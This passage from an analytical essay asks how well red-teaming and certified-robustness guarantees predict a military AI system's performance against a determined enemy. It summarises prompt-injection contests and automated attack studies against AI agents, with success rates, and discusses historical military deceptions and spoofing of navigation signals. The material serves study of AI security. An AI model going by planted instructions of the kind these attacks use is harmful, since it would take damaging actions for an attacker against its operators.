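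The learning defence relies on a language model to judge whether each completed episode caused harm. The navy has no such judge for a freighter it wrongly let pass, because the navy's log shows an ordinary ship.

### Public contests and newer models

Since late 2025, the security company Gray Swan has run a contest with government institutes and AI developers that has produced a large public record of people attacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks. To succeed, they had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

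Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts, and at least one succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios. The attempt rate averages over beginners and experts. The number of scenarios with a successful attack matters more to an enemy who needs only one working text.

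Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. A small red team could easily have missed the weakness in Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, a team that made 100 attempts would have had a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing.

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted text. Contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to find that out. But the contestants controlled only one piece of text and had only one turn, so the bound doesn't apply to an enemy who plants several documents over a month.

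Afterwards, the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses the same asymmetry. If a red team replays attacks developed on weak models against the navy's system, they may therefore all fail without providing much evidence that the system is secure.

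The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies sell them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that replayed attacks from the contest now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, these replayed attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the model being tested.

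Automated attackers also vary widely in strength. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier programs, trained by trial and error, found no successful attacks against frontier models. One had beaten GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so the targets may have improved since. A stronger program in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) succeeded on its first try in 29 per cent of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contest participants had averaged 1 per cent per attempt against the same model, though the two rates may be based on different ways of counting attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 was again much more resistant.

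Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured attacker strength directly. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent reads a planted text while doing a task. In each scenario, 16 copies of an attacking model shared notes and together made up to 320 attempts. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
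|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Newer Gemini models resist attacks much better than older ones, but the three lowest-ranked models also date from 2026 and almost always gave in. The capability that makes Argon the best defender also makes it the best attacker, so an enemy with a model of that class benefits from such progress too.

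The researchers switched off Google's external filters. The planted texts asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so the test did not measure whether a model would have refused to do damage. In a separate test with the filters on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Nobody has published such a test on a military system.

### What an enemy has that a red team lacks

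All these attackers, human or automated, worked under rules set for them. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found that the time allowed generally ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. A state that expects to run an embargo one day can prepare for years, and it learns as it goes. In one of the DeepMind comparisons, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the Argon attacker in 35 per cent of scenarios when the attacker started each one afresh, but in only 5 per cent when the attacker kept a record of what had worked before.

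An enemy government can also spend more than a red team. The first Gray Swan contest offered $40,000 in prizes, or about $86 per participant. A government can pay specialists a salary, buy the same radar from the same manufacturer and build a copy of the strait's traffic to practise on. Extra effort also seems to help, judging by the DeepMind figures. The attacker succeeded against Argon in 13 scenarios when allowed 150 attempts, and in 34 when allowed 320.

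Attackers look for what they are rewarded for finding. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the shortest successful text on each challenge earned $200, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening texts that already worked. A smuggler gets paid when the cargo arrives and doesn't care whether his method is short or original. A red team paid by the navy may also be under pressure not to delay the system by another year, whereas the enemy's engineers would be glad to find a flaw that delayed it.

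Even the wording of a red team's instructions affects its results. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks with the same attacking program, varying only its instructions. Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very exactly led to more successful attacks than those in between. Examples of harm raised the success rate, and explicit definitions of harm lowered it. These attackers were language models, and human teams may react differently. But instructions also limit which harms a human team can find, and an enemy is not bound by them.

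The enemy also knows his own equipment. His engineers built the decoy, measured its echo and decided which night to use it. A red team has to imitate that decoy from intelligence reports, and armies tend to keep their best deceptions secret until war. If the enemy has built a transmitter that nobody on the navy's side has heard of, the red team will not include it in its tests, even when told to "think like the enemy."

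Navy red teams must also obey the law, and many exercises forbid additional actions. False satellite signals in a busy strait could put real tankers on a collision course, so a team can broadcast them only on a closed range or in a simulation. In war, the law permits many deceptions and forbids others, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack. An enemy may use the permitted ones freely and may also use the forbidden ones.

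Finally, an enemy can combine deception with force. He can blind one sensor with a missile and deceive the other, or accept the loss of a ship and crew to get another ship through.

### A fire in the strait

Suppose a hostile state wants the freighter with the twelve crates of rifles to reach port. One evening a missile destroys the navy's radar on the headland. An hour later the state's agents set fire to a passenger ferry in mid-strait. Ships have a duty to help people in danger at sea, so six merchant ships, including the freighter, turn towards the ferry.

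The freighter broadcasts its true position, and its manifest lists pump parts, as before. Its course is odd, but so are the courses of the five legitimate ships around it, because all six are heading to a rescue. The watch system does not recommend boarding. Even if it did, the officer on duty would probably refuse to stop a ship on its way to a rescue, and his patrol boats would be busy pulling passengers out of the water. By morning the freighter has resumed its voyage.

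A red team could test parts of this by disconnecting the radar, replaying distress calls into a simulator and seeing whether the software still checks the freighter's papers. It wouldn't burn a ferry with people aboard or fire on its own radar. It might not think of the combination either, because nothing the enemy does to the AI model would look like an attack to a specialist. The officer in a simulation also knows that nobody is drowning, so he or she may act differently than in a real attack.

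### Does access to the model make a red team the harsher test?

Supporters of red-teaming can reasonably reply that if experts fail to break the system, a less informed enemy should fail too. The navy's red team can have the model's parameters, its training data and a full description of its defences, while a smuggler probably has none of these.

The notation from the certificate shows when this is right. Let *A* again be the set of everything the enemy can do, and let *R* be the set of everything the red team can do. Let *p*(red) be the lowest probability of correct behaviour over all of *R*. If *R* contains *A*, then

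*p*(red) ≤ *p*(war),

so the system does at least as well against the enemy as in the red team's worst case. The reply therefore depends on two conditions. The red team must be able to do everything the enemy can, and it must actually find the worst case, or come close to it.

Small changes to the input of a known sensor come nearest to meeting both conditions. RAND's attacks on an image classifier did the most damage when the attacker knew everything about the model, and they altered pixels directly, which an enemy without access to the computer can't do. Searching for such changes also takes little computing power. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms broke defences for image models far more effectively than any human could. If a navy's image model survived a thorough search of this kind, that would be strong evidence that painted decks wouldn't fool it.

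Access to the parameters helps less with text. The same researchers found that methods which calculate an attack from the model's internals are still unreliable for language. Their contestants broke all 29 shared scenarios without such access and without knowing whether a defence was in place. Knowledge does help somewhat, since full knowledge of the MELON defence raised the search program's success from 76 to 95 per cent on one model. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon, which had resisted every attack by Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted only 92 per cent once the attacker could read its reasoning. A red team with such access is a harsher test against planted instructions than one without it, but it still has to search for wording that works.

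The reply fails when the enemy can do something that isn't in *R*, such as use a new reflector or transmitter. The model's parameters determine how it will process a given radar picture, but they contain no information about which pictures the enemy has learned to produce.

A false but plausible story is a harder case. When the model reads the forged manifest and reports pump parts, it has made no mistake. A red team could study every parameter without finding a fault, because the error comes from the manifest, which misstates what is in the crates. To invent stories as good as the enemy's, the team would need to know which companies the enemy has set up, which port officials it has bribed and what its ships usually carry.

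A red team also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. The Gray Swan organisers told contestants exactly which action to produce. If the navy tells its red team to get weapons past the system, the team will search for weapons that the system misses. It won't look for a way to make the navy board a particular neutral tanker, or to cause so many false alarms that the crew switches the system off. An enemy may want either outcome and has no reason to reveal his aim.

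### What a clean result supports

According to Nasr and colleagues, the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A clean result means that attackers of a certain kind, with certain access and a certain amount of effort, found nothing.

Tests of Gemini 4 Argon show how much a result depends on the attacker and the number of attempts. Three weaker Gemini models attacked it in 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts in each, and none succeeded in any of them. (A second table in the same report puts the model's resistance to the best of the three at 99.1 rather than 100 per cent.) By the 3/*n* rule, a tester could state with 95 per cent confidence that such attackers would succeed in fewer than 3 per cent of scenarios of this type. A stronger attacker then faced the same model in the same scenarios and succeeded in 13 within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. The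 3 per cent bound was sound for the weaker attackers, but the stronger one exceeded it by a factor of more than ten when allowed 320 attempts.

If the navy's red team finds nothing, the navy could write:

> Six specialists with full access to version 3 of the watch system spent two weeks looking for a way to get a ship carrying weapons past it, and found none. They could alter broadcasts, cargo papers and the appearance of decks, but could not jam any sensor.

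The red team's failure is useful evidence about less capable opponents. A fishing crew that smuggles in its spare time has less skill and less access than the six specialists, so the navy can reasonably expect it to fail too. The result is much weaker evidence about a state that can work on the problem for two years, jam the radar and forge a company's whole history. It is no evidence about an enemy who wants the navy to board the wrong ship, because nobody on the red team tried to make that happen.

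## Why do armies hold back deceptions until war, and how fast do defenders adapt?

A deception works best against an opponent who has never seen it. Once the navy has seen a false signal, it can warn its officers, adjust its radar or retrain its model. A hostile state with a good trick therefore has reason to save it until it matters most. Until then, neither the navy's testers nor its red team can test the model against it.

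Suppose the state has a transmitter that will get ships past the watch system for three weeks before the navy works out what is happening and stops it. In that time, the state could land 3 cargoes in peacetime or 30 in a war. Waiting is risky because a defector might reveal the transmitter. If that risk is 10 per cent a year and any war would start in five years, the secret has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of lasting until then. If war came, the state would therefore land an average of 17.7 cargoes by waiting. Waiting is better than landing 3 cargoes now as long as the state puts the chance of war above about 17 per cent.

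An opponent who has seen a deception can also copy it. Britain held back one of the most effective radar deceptions of the Second World War for more than a year because it feared the enemy would do this.

### Why Britain waited to use Window

A strip of foil half as long as a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo for its size. By early 1942, British researchers had worked out that bombers could drop bundles of such strips and fill German radar screens with false echoes. They called the strips Window. The Chiefs of Staff approved their use in April 1942, but bombers did not drop them over Germany until July 1943.

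Ministers and commanders feared that Germany would copy the Window strips and blind the radar that protected British cities. The fear made sense after the bombing of 1940 and 1941, but it persisted after the German bomber force had shrunk. In March 1943 the Air Ministry thought that Germany could send at most 150 to 200 long-range bombers against England, and by June it had halved that figure. Between 1 April and 14 July, Britain lost 858 bombers in its air offensive, and Germany lost an estimated 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), estimated that Window might have saved 230 of the British bombers, and 16 of the German ones if Germany had copied it.

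Secrecy was only one reason for the delay. In April 1943 officials discovered that the factories had made too few strips, and in the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then put off the first use again until after the invasion of Sicily. At the final meeting in July, the minister responsible for civil defence still worried about retaliation, and Winston Churchill took personal responsibility for going ahead.

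Germany had also invented the strips. O'Dell, an RAF officer, writes in the essay *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, responded to German experiments in 1942 by banning all further work on the strips, even on defences against them, because he too feared that the secret would reach the enemy. Britain modified its own radars to limit the strips' effect before it first dropped them.

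### Hamburg, July 1943

German night defence relied on a chain of boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box, a long-range radar gave the first warning. Then one shorter-range Würzburg radar tracked a bomber while another guided a fighter to within sight of it. Würzburg radars also aimed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights. The Würzburgs used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres and the fighters' own radar used 61 centimetres, close enough for strips about 27 centimetres long to disrupt both.

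On the night of 24 July 1943, 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg released 92 million strips. According to O'Dell, the echoes resembled those of 11,000 aircraft. Fighter crews chased targets that did not exist, ground controllers told pilots they could no longer guide them, and searchlights swung at random. The RAF returned three times within ten days.

| Raid on Hamburg | Share of bombers lost |
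|---|---|
| July 1942, in similar weather, without Window | 7.2% |
| First raid with Window | 1.5% |
| Second | 2.2% |
| Third | 3.6% |
| Fourth | 4.1% |

Losses vary a great deal from raid to raid, so the fall from 7.2 to 1.5 per cent probably overstates the strips' effect. Over 33 major raids on Germany between late July and mid-November, the RAF lost 4.1 per cent of its bombers, against 4.7 per cent in the preceding campaign over the Ruhr. That was a drop of about an eighth, and British planners had hoped for about a third. The comparison is uneven because many of the later targets had fewer guns, which helped the bombers, but the flights were longer, which gave German fighters more time to find them.

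### How Germany adapted

The German air force changed its tactics before it changed its radar. Pilots of single-engined fighters looked for bombers by eye over the target, against the light of fires and searchlights. Ground controllers stopped guiding each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the position of the bomber stream. The strips made this easier because their echoes marked the bombers' route. Twin-engined fighters used the commentary to join the stream and attack along the way. They first did so in strength on 17 August, 24 days after the first use of Window, and the RAF lost 7 per cent of the aircraft it sent that night.

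Two weeks later, German aircraft dropped bright parachute flares above the bombers over Berlin. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of an official history, gives losses of 7.6 per cent for that raid and 6.3 per cent for the next one, in early September.

New equipment took longer, but by early 1944 most German night fighters carried a radar on frequencies that the strips did not affect. In January the RAF lost 6.3 per cent of the bombers it sent over Germany, and on a raid on Nuremberg in March it lost 95 out of 795. O'Dell attributes part of the German recovery to receivers that picked up the bombers' own radar, rather than to better resistance to the strips.

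Germany also had a head start. The Government of Canada records that on the night of 3 July, three weeks before Hamburg, Germany was already experimenting with attacks on bombers by single-engined fighters without radar. A defender that had not begun work on an alternative would probably have needed more than 24 days to adapt.

Some of the defences never fully recovered. On 24 March 1944, strong winds scattered the bombers and their strips. The RAF lost 72 aircraft, and its analysts attributed 50 of the losses to radar-guided guns. The strips were still protecting bombers from those guns on an ordinary night, eight months after Hamburg, even though the defenders thoroughly understood the trick.

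### Settings kept for war

Armed forces also avoid using some modes of their own radars, radios, weapons and countermeasures in peacetime. These are called wartime reserve modes. A warship's radar might use one set of frequencies and pulse patterns during exercises, where foreign ships and aircraft can record them, and keep another set for combat. A reserve mode gives an advantage only while the opponent doesn't know about it.

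The RAF did something similar with Oboe, a system of radio signals from England that told aircraft when to release their bombs or flares. In January 1944 the Germans recovered an Oboe set from a crashed aircraft and began jamming the signals within a week. According to O'Dell, the share of accurate hits fell from 90 per cent to under 25 per cent. The British had expected this and immediately switched to versions on other wavelengths. They kept the old signal running as a decoy, and this fooled the Germans for more than six months.

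Reserve modes are a particular problem for software that learns from recordings. Suppose a navy adds a receiver that identifies warships by their radar signals, and trains its model on ten years of peacetime recordings. When war begins and a hostile frigate switches to its reserve mode, the model may report an unknown ship or mistake the frigate for something else. Another ten years of peacetime recordings would not have helped, because the enemy does not use that mode in peacetime.

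A defender can also keep a model in reserve. Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data, building a separate model from each part and replacing the model in service if an enemy steals it. However, splitting the data made the models much less accurate under attack. Three classifiers, each trained on a third of the data, were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time under a black-box attack, compared with 18 per cent for a classifier trained on all the data and attacked in the same way. They advise the method only where theft of the model is likely.

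### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999 to drive them out of Kosovo. Yugoslav troops set out dummy tanks, built fake artillery from logs and old truck wheels, and hid their real vehicles. The Pentagon announced large numbers of destroyed vehicles when the bombing ended, and NATO lowered those numbers after a review that September. In May 2000, *Newsweek* published the findings of a US Air Force team that had searched Kosovo for wrecks.

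| | Pentagon claim, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Wrecks found by the Air Force team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

Decoys explain only part of the gap. Pilots can count the same vehicle twice, and the Yugoslav army had time to tow damaged vehicles away, so the number of wrecks on the ground is only a minimum for the number of vehicles hit. NATO's review also used cockpit video and other evidence, and NATO defended its higher figures. But a pilot who bombs a dummy sees an explosion and may report a destroyed tank. If NATO had trained a target-recognition model on those reports, the model would have learned from some dummies labeled as tanks.

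### Guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by satellite navigation. US forces had used it in combat since 2007, mostly against opponents with little ability to jam it. Russia could jam satellite signals over a wide area. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur had hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent six weeks later. *The Washington Post*, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported in May 2024 that the rate had dropped below 10 per cent.

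The firing records behind these figures are not public, so outsiders can't check the six-week period or how the gunners counted hits. If the percentages are roughly right, a crew that had needed one or two shells per target came to need about 17. The shell had not changed, but its long record showed how it performed when the satellite signal got through, and Russia could stop that signal.

### From detection to a repaired system

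A defender has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, build a repair and get it to the units that need it. Zhang and colleagues looked back at the radar contest of the Second World War and concluded that the side that does this faster gains the advantage. They give rough times for an AI system under attack:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Highly variable |
| Develop software patches, countermeasures and new tactics | Days to weeks |
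| Send out the new software | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

These are the researchers' judgements, and no one has timed these steps on AI systems in a war. The range for detection is wide because detection depends on luck, automatic alerts and how often people check the system's output. Germany noticed Window within minutes because every radar screen filled up at once, whereas a smuggler's trick gives no such obvious sign. Germany also already knew what Window was.

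Suppose a smuggler uses a new trick to send two ships a week through the strait, and the navy boards a random 5 per cent of the ships that its system lets pass. On average, the navy catches one of his ships after 20 attempts, or ten weeks. If it then needs ten days to write a patch and three weeks to train its officers, the trick works for 101 days. Writing the patch in one day would shorten this to 92 days, and boarding 10 per cent of ships would instead shorten it to 66.

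Diagnosing the failure can add to the delay. When the navy finds rifles aboard a ship that the system had cleared, it may not know whether the model misidentified what was on deck, relied on a forged manifest or received a false position. If the navy patches the wrong cause, the same trick will still work.

Updating the software takes hours, but retraining the people who use it takes weeks. In the strait, the officer who makes the final decision will therefore work for several weeks after an update without having practised with the system's new behaviour. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon pay for support teams that can quickly detect, identify and respond to attacks on AI.

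### How fast things change in Ukraine

Analysts agree that the exchange of measures and countermeasures has sped up in Ukraine, but there is much less public evidence on how long each round takes. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a report from the US think tank New America, lists a "faster and better integrated adaptation battle" among six trends changing military deception. Defense One (2025) gives almost the same list, so the two count as one judgement.

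Patt testified that a new weapon works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. That is hard to reconcile with his own example unless Excalibur's decline began well before the six weeks were up. One figure is also unlikely to fit both a drone's radio software and an artillery shell, because a force can replace software overnight but has to manufacture a new antenna.

An older countermeasure can remain useful even after the enemy adapts. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook ground in Operation Vivaldi. The corps' deputy commander said that strict secrecy and a "dome" of jammers and direction finders had helped to disrupt about 20,000 Russian drones, War on the Rocks reports. The claim serves Ukraine's interests, but if the number is even roughly right, many Russian drones could still be jammed after more than four years of war.

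In October 2026, Maurin conjectured that a new decoy's false signature will fool target-sorting software from its first appearance until the enemy retrains the software on confirmed examples. He described the length of this period as "unknown but likely short".

Maurin founded the decoy company Fog Defence, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. A short useful life could put buyers off, but it may also suit a company that can sell new signatures when the old ones stop working. His conjecture also depends on having "confirmed examples", because an army can retrain its system only after someone has found out that the target was false. Over Hamburg everyone knew at once, whereas in Kosovo the two sides of the argument were still disputing the number of real kills a year later. The period Maurin describes could therefore last days for a decoy that lands in a field where soldiers can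 examine it, and much longer for one that the enemy blows up from a distance and counts as a success.

### Could intelligence reveal the deception first?

Spies, defectors and captured equipment might reveal a reserved deception before the war, and the navy could then include it in its tests. The RAF's search for the frequency of the German night-fighter radar shows that this can work. According to the Government of Canada, the RAF first sent out specially equipped aircraft alone as bait, but the Germans guessed their purpose and did not attack them. In December 1942 another aircraft flew with the bombers towards Frankfurt and then turned away like a straggler. A night fighter attacked it, and the wireless operator, though badly wounded, got the readings home. The following May a German crew defected in an aircraft carrying the radar, which let the British confirm that Window would work against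 it.

The RAF could record that radar because German crews used it every night. An eavesdropper can't record a transmitter that is sitting in a warehouse or a reserve mode that nobody has switched on. To learn about either, the navy would need a source inside the enemy's armed forces or a piece of the equipment.

A defender can also know about a deception and still be unprepared for it. Germany understood the foil strips well before Hamburg, but Göring's ban on experiments left its radars exposed. Secrecy caused this failure. Work on a countermeasure reveals the trick to more people, so a force that hopes to use the trick itself may prefer to leave its own systems unprotected. Britain did prepare its radars. German bombers achieved little when they dropped strips over England in October 1943, partly because of this preparation and partly because the German force was very small by then.

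Knowing only that a tactic exists helps testers even less. It was well known by 2022 that satellite signals could be jammed, and by 1999 that armies build dummy tanks. Testers need to know the strength, frequency and location of the jamming, or what the dummy looks like from the air, early enough to change the system.

### Each repair needs a new test

A certificate covers only the version the navy tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that protecting a model against a specific attack is often trivial once someone has detected the attack. But retraining changes the model's parameters, so the new version may make errors on ships that the old one handled correctly. If the navy keeps the old version to preserve its certificate, the smuggler can go on using his trick.

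Suppose a full test takes eight weeks and the enemy introduces a new deception every six. Assume, in the navy's favor, that it detects each deception and writes the repair on the first day, and that it can test several versions at once.

If the navy sends out each repair immediately, it replaces every version after six weeks, two weeks before that version's test is complete, so it never has a fully tested system in service. If it waits for the test, each repair arrives eight weeks after the deception it is meant to stop. By then the next deception has been in use for two weeks, so the system is always vulnerable to at least one deception the navy already knows about.

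The navy could save time by repeating only the tests that seem relevant to the repair. For example, after retraining the model to change how it reads painted decks, the navy might skip the trials with forged manifests. That is reasonable if separate programs handle the two. But if one model handles both, the retraining may also have changed how it reads manifests, and the navy would not have tested for this.

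## What can be guaranteed whatever the enemy feeds in?

If the navy had a guarantee that held for every input, known or unknown, it would not have to counter each new trick. The guarantee would still hold when an enemy used a secret transmitter that no spy had discovered. Several defences offer something like this, but each covers only certain inputs or certain actions.

Let *G* be the set of inputs that a guarantee covers, and let *A* again be the set of everything the enemy can do. If *G* contains all of *A*, the guarantee holds in war as well as in tests. Otherwise, the enemy can do something that the guarantee doesn't cover.

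### A vote among noisy copies

The guarantees with the strongest mathematical support are for image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved one for a method that classifies a picture by vote. The computer makes thousands of copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

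Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p*B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the original picture can alter the winner if the size of the change is below the radius

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

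The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. Noisy copies of a picture and noisy copies of a slightly altered one look much alike, so a small alteration cannot swing the vote far. Cohen and colleagues show that a change of size *d* lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*A) by at most *d*/σ. The winning label therefore keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ is above zero, or equivalently *d* is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*A). In the example that is 0.5 × 2.33, again about 1.16. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works or what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even against an enemy who has captured the drone. The guarantee cannot be made larger, because for any change bigger than *R*, some classifier with the same two probabilities would switch its label.

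The computer can't calculate *p*A exactly, so it estimates it by sampling, much as the navy estimated its failure rate. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p*A is above 0.9993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.5, the radius can then be at most about 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise that limit only to 1.9.

Sampling is more reliable here than in the trials with boats, because the navy's own computer draws the noise from a distribution that the enemy can't change, even though he chooses the picture.

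### What a radius of 1.16 means for a picture

The size of a change to an image is calculated by squaring the change in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, alter 100 pixels by 10 per cent of the brightness range, or alter 1,000 pixels by 3 per cent.

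A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. A distance of 1.16, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.3 per cent of the range, which nobody would notice. Suppose a crew paints a pattern that fills a square of 30 by 30 pixels in the drone's picture, less than 2 per cent of the area, and changes every value in the square by half the range. The distance is then about 26, or 22 times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the vote may still give the right answer.

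A dummy vehicle lies outside the guarantee for another reason. It is a real object, photographed clearly, and nobody has altered the picture. If the model confidently labels the dummy as a tank, the guarantee means only that slightly different pictures of it will also get the label "tank". *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, stresses that such a proof establishes stability, not correctness. A proof of correctness would need access to the truth at the moment of use, and the tutorial says that "no current paradigm comes close".

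*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the guarantees from smoothing as covering additive perturbations, which are changes added to individual input values. A different camera angle or a new superstructure also changes pixel values, but usually by far too much for the guarantees to cover.

The idea of a safe distance doesn't work for a manifest. Changing "rifles" to "pump parts" takes only two words, but a system that reads manifests should change its answer when those words change, so a guarantee that it wouldn't would be a defect. The smuggler has also written a false manifest from scratch, so the navy has no true one to measure the distance from.

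### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers count a test picture as certified at a given radius if the method labels it correctly and proves that no change smaller than that radius can alter the label. This kind of certification is much narrower than a state's certificate, which is a promise about a whole system. The usual hard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

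Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the vote by cleaning each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it. The cleaning sometimes distorts a picture, so they searched for the noise that led to the worst distortions and trained the classifier on the results. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, and used no noise. Dividing the winning score's lead over the runner-up by √2 gives a safe radius after a single run, and the guarantee is certain rather than very probable.

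| Work | Radius | Certified | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

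Results have improved since 2019, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their result of 64 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 54 and 73 per cent. Hu and colleagues used a model with 2 billion parameters and improved on earlier networks of their type by 8 percentage points at radius 1.0, but they still certified fewer than a quarter of the pictures. A larger radius also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

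Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or more than 108 seconds per picture. At that rate, certifying every frame from a drone camera that films 30 frames a second would take more than 3,000 such processors. The navy could use fewer copies, certify only an occasional frame, or train a second network to predict the result of the vote, as *RRISE* does.

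Another type of guarantee suits painted patterns better because it covers changes of any strength within a limited area. The computer places a blank mask over the picture in enough different positions that at least one must hide the attacker's patch, then checks whether the labels agree. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained two networks on masked pictures of road signs. The share of pictures with a guarantee against any patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image rose from 1.7 to 53.5 per cent for one network and from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent for the other. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points respectively.

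Those are good results for a small loss, but each picture took 666 runs of the network, and all the patches were digital. The experimenters trained each network only once and tested it on 2,000 of the 12,630 test pictures. In the strait, the guarantee would hold only if the crew's paint covered no more than 2.4 per cent of the drone's picture, and a crew with enough paint could cover the whole deck.

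### Limits outside the model

The navy can also restrict what the model's output can do, without making the model more reliable. Suppose a model chooses a patrol drone's course. A short conventional program between the model and the rudder accepts a course only if it keeps the drone within a permitted area. The National Academies describe such watchdogs as a common approach. A watchdog compares the AI's output with preset limits and takes control when the output exceeds them.

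These limits hold for every input to the model, including those nobody has imagined. The designer doesn't have to understand the model, because the program applies the same limits to every proposed course, whether it comes from sound reasoning, a software fault or a planted instruction. Engineers can also check a few hundred lines of fixed code far more thoroughly than billions of parameters.

The program, though, enforces the limit only on the position the drone's receiver calculates. If that position is never more than 10 metres from the true one, engineers can set the program's boundary 10 metres inside the real boundary, and the drone will stay within the permitted area. The error caused by a false satellite signal has no such maximum. If the signal shifts the calculated position by ten miles, the drone can cross into another state's waters without the program detecting a violation. Preventing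 that would require a ten-mile safety margin, which would leave no permitted area in a strait 20 miles across.

Limits that don't depend on outside signals are harder to defeat. A drone with fuel for one hour at 60 miles an hour can't end up more than 60 miles from its launch point in still air, whatever signals it receives. A governor on a boat's engine limits the boat's speed through the water, though a current can still carry it faster over the ground. But such limits are coarse. A 60-mile range may let a drone reach places it shouldn't go and still be too short for its mission.

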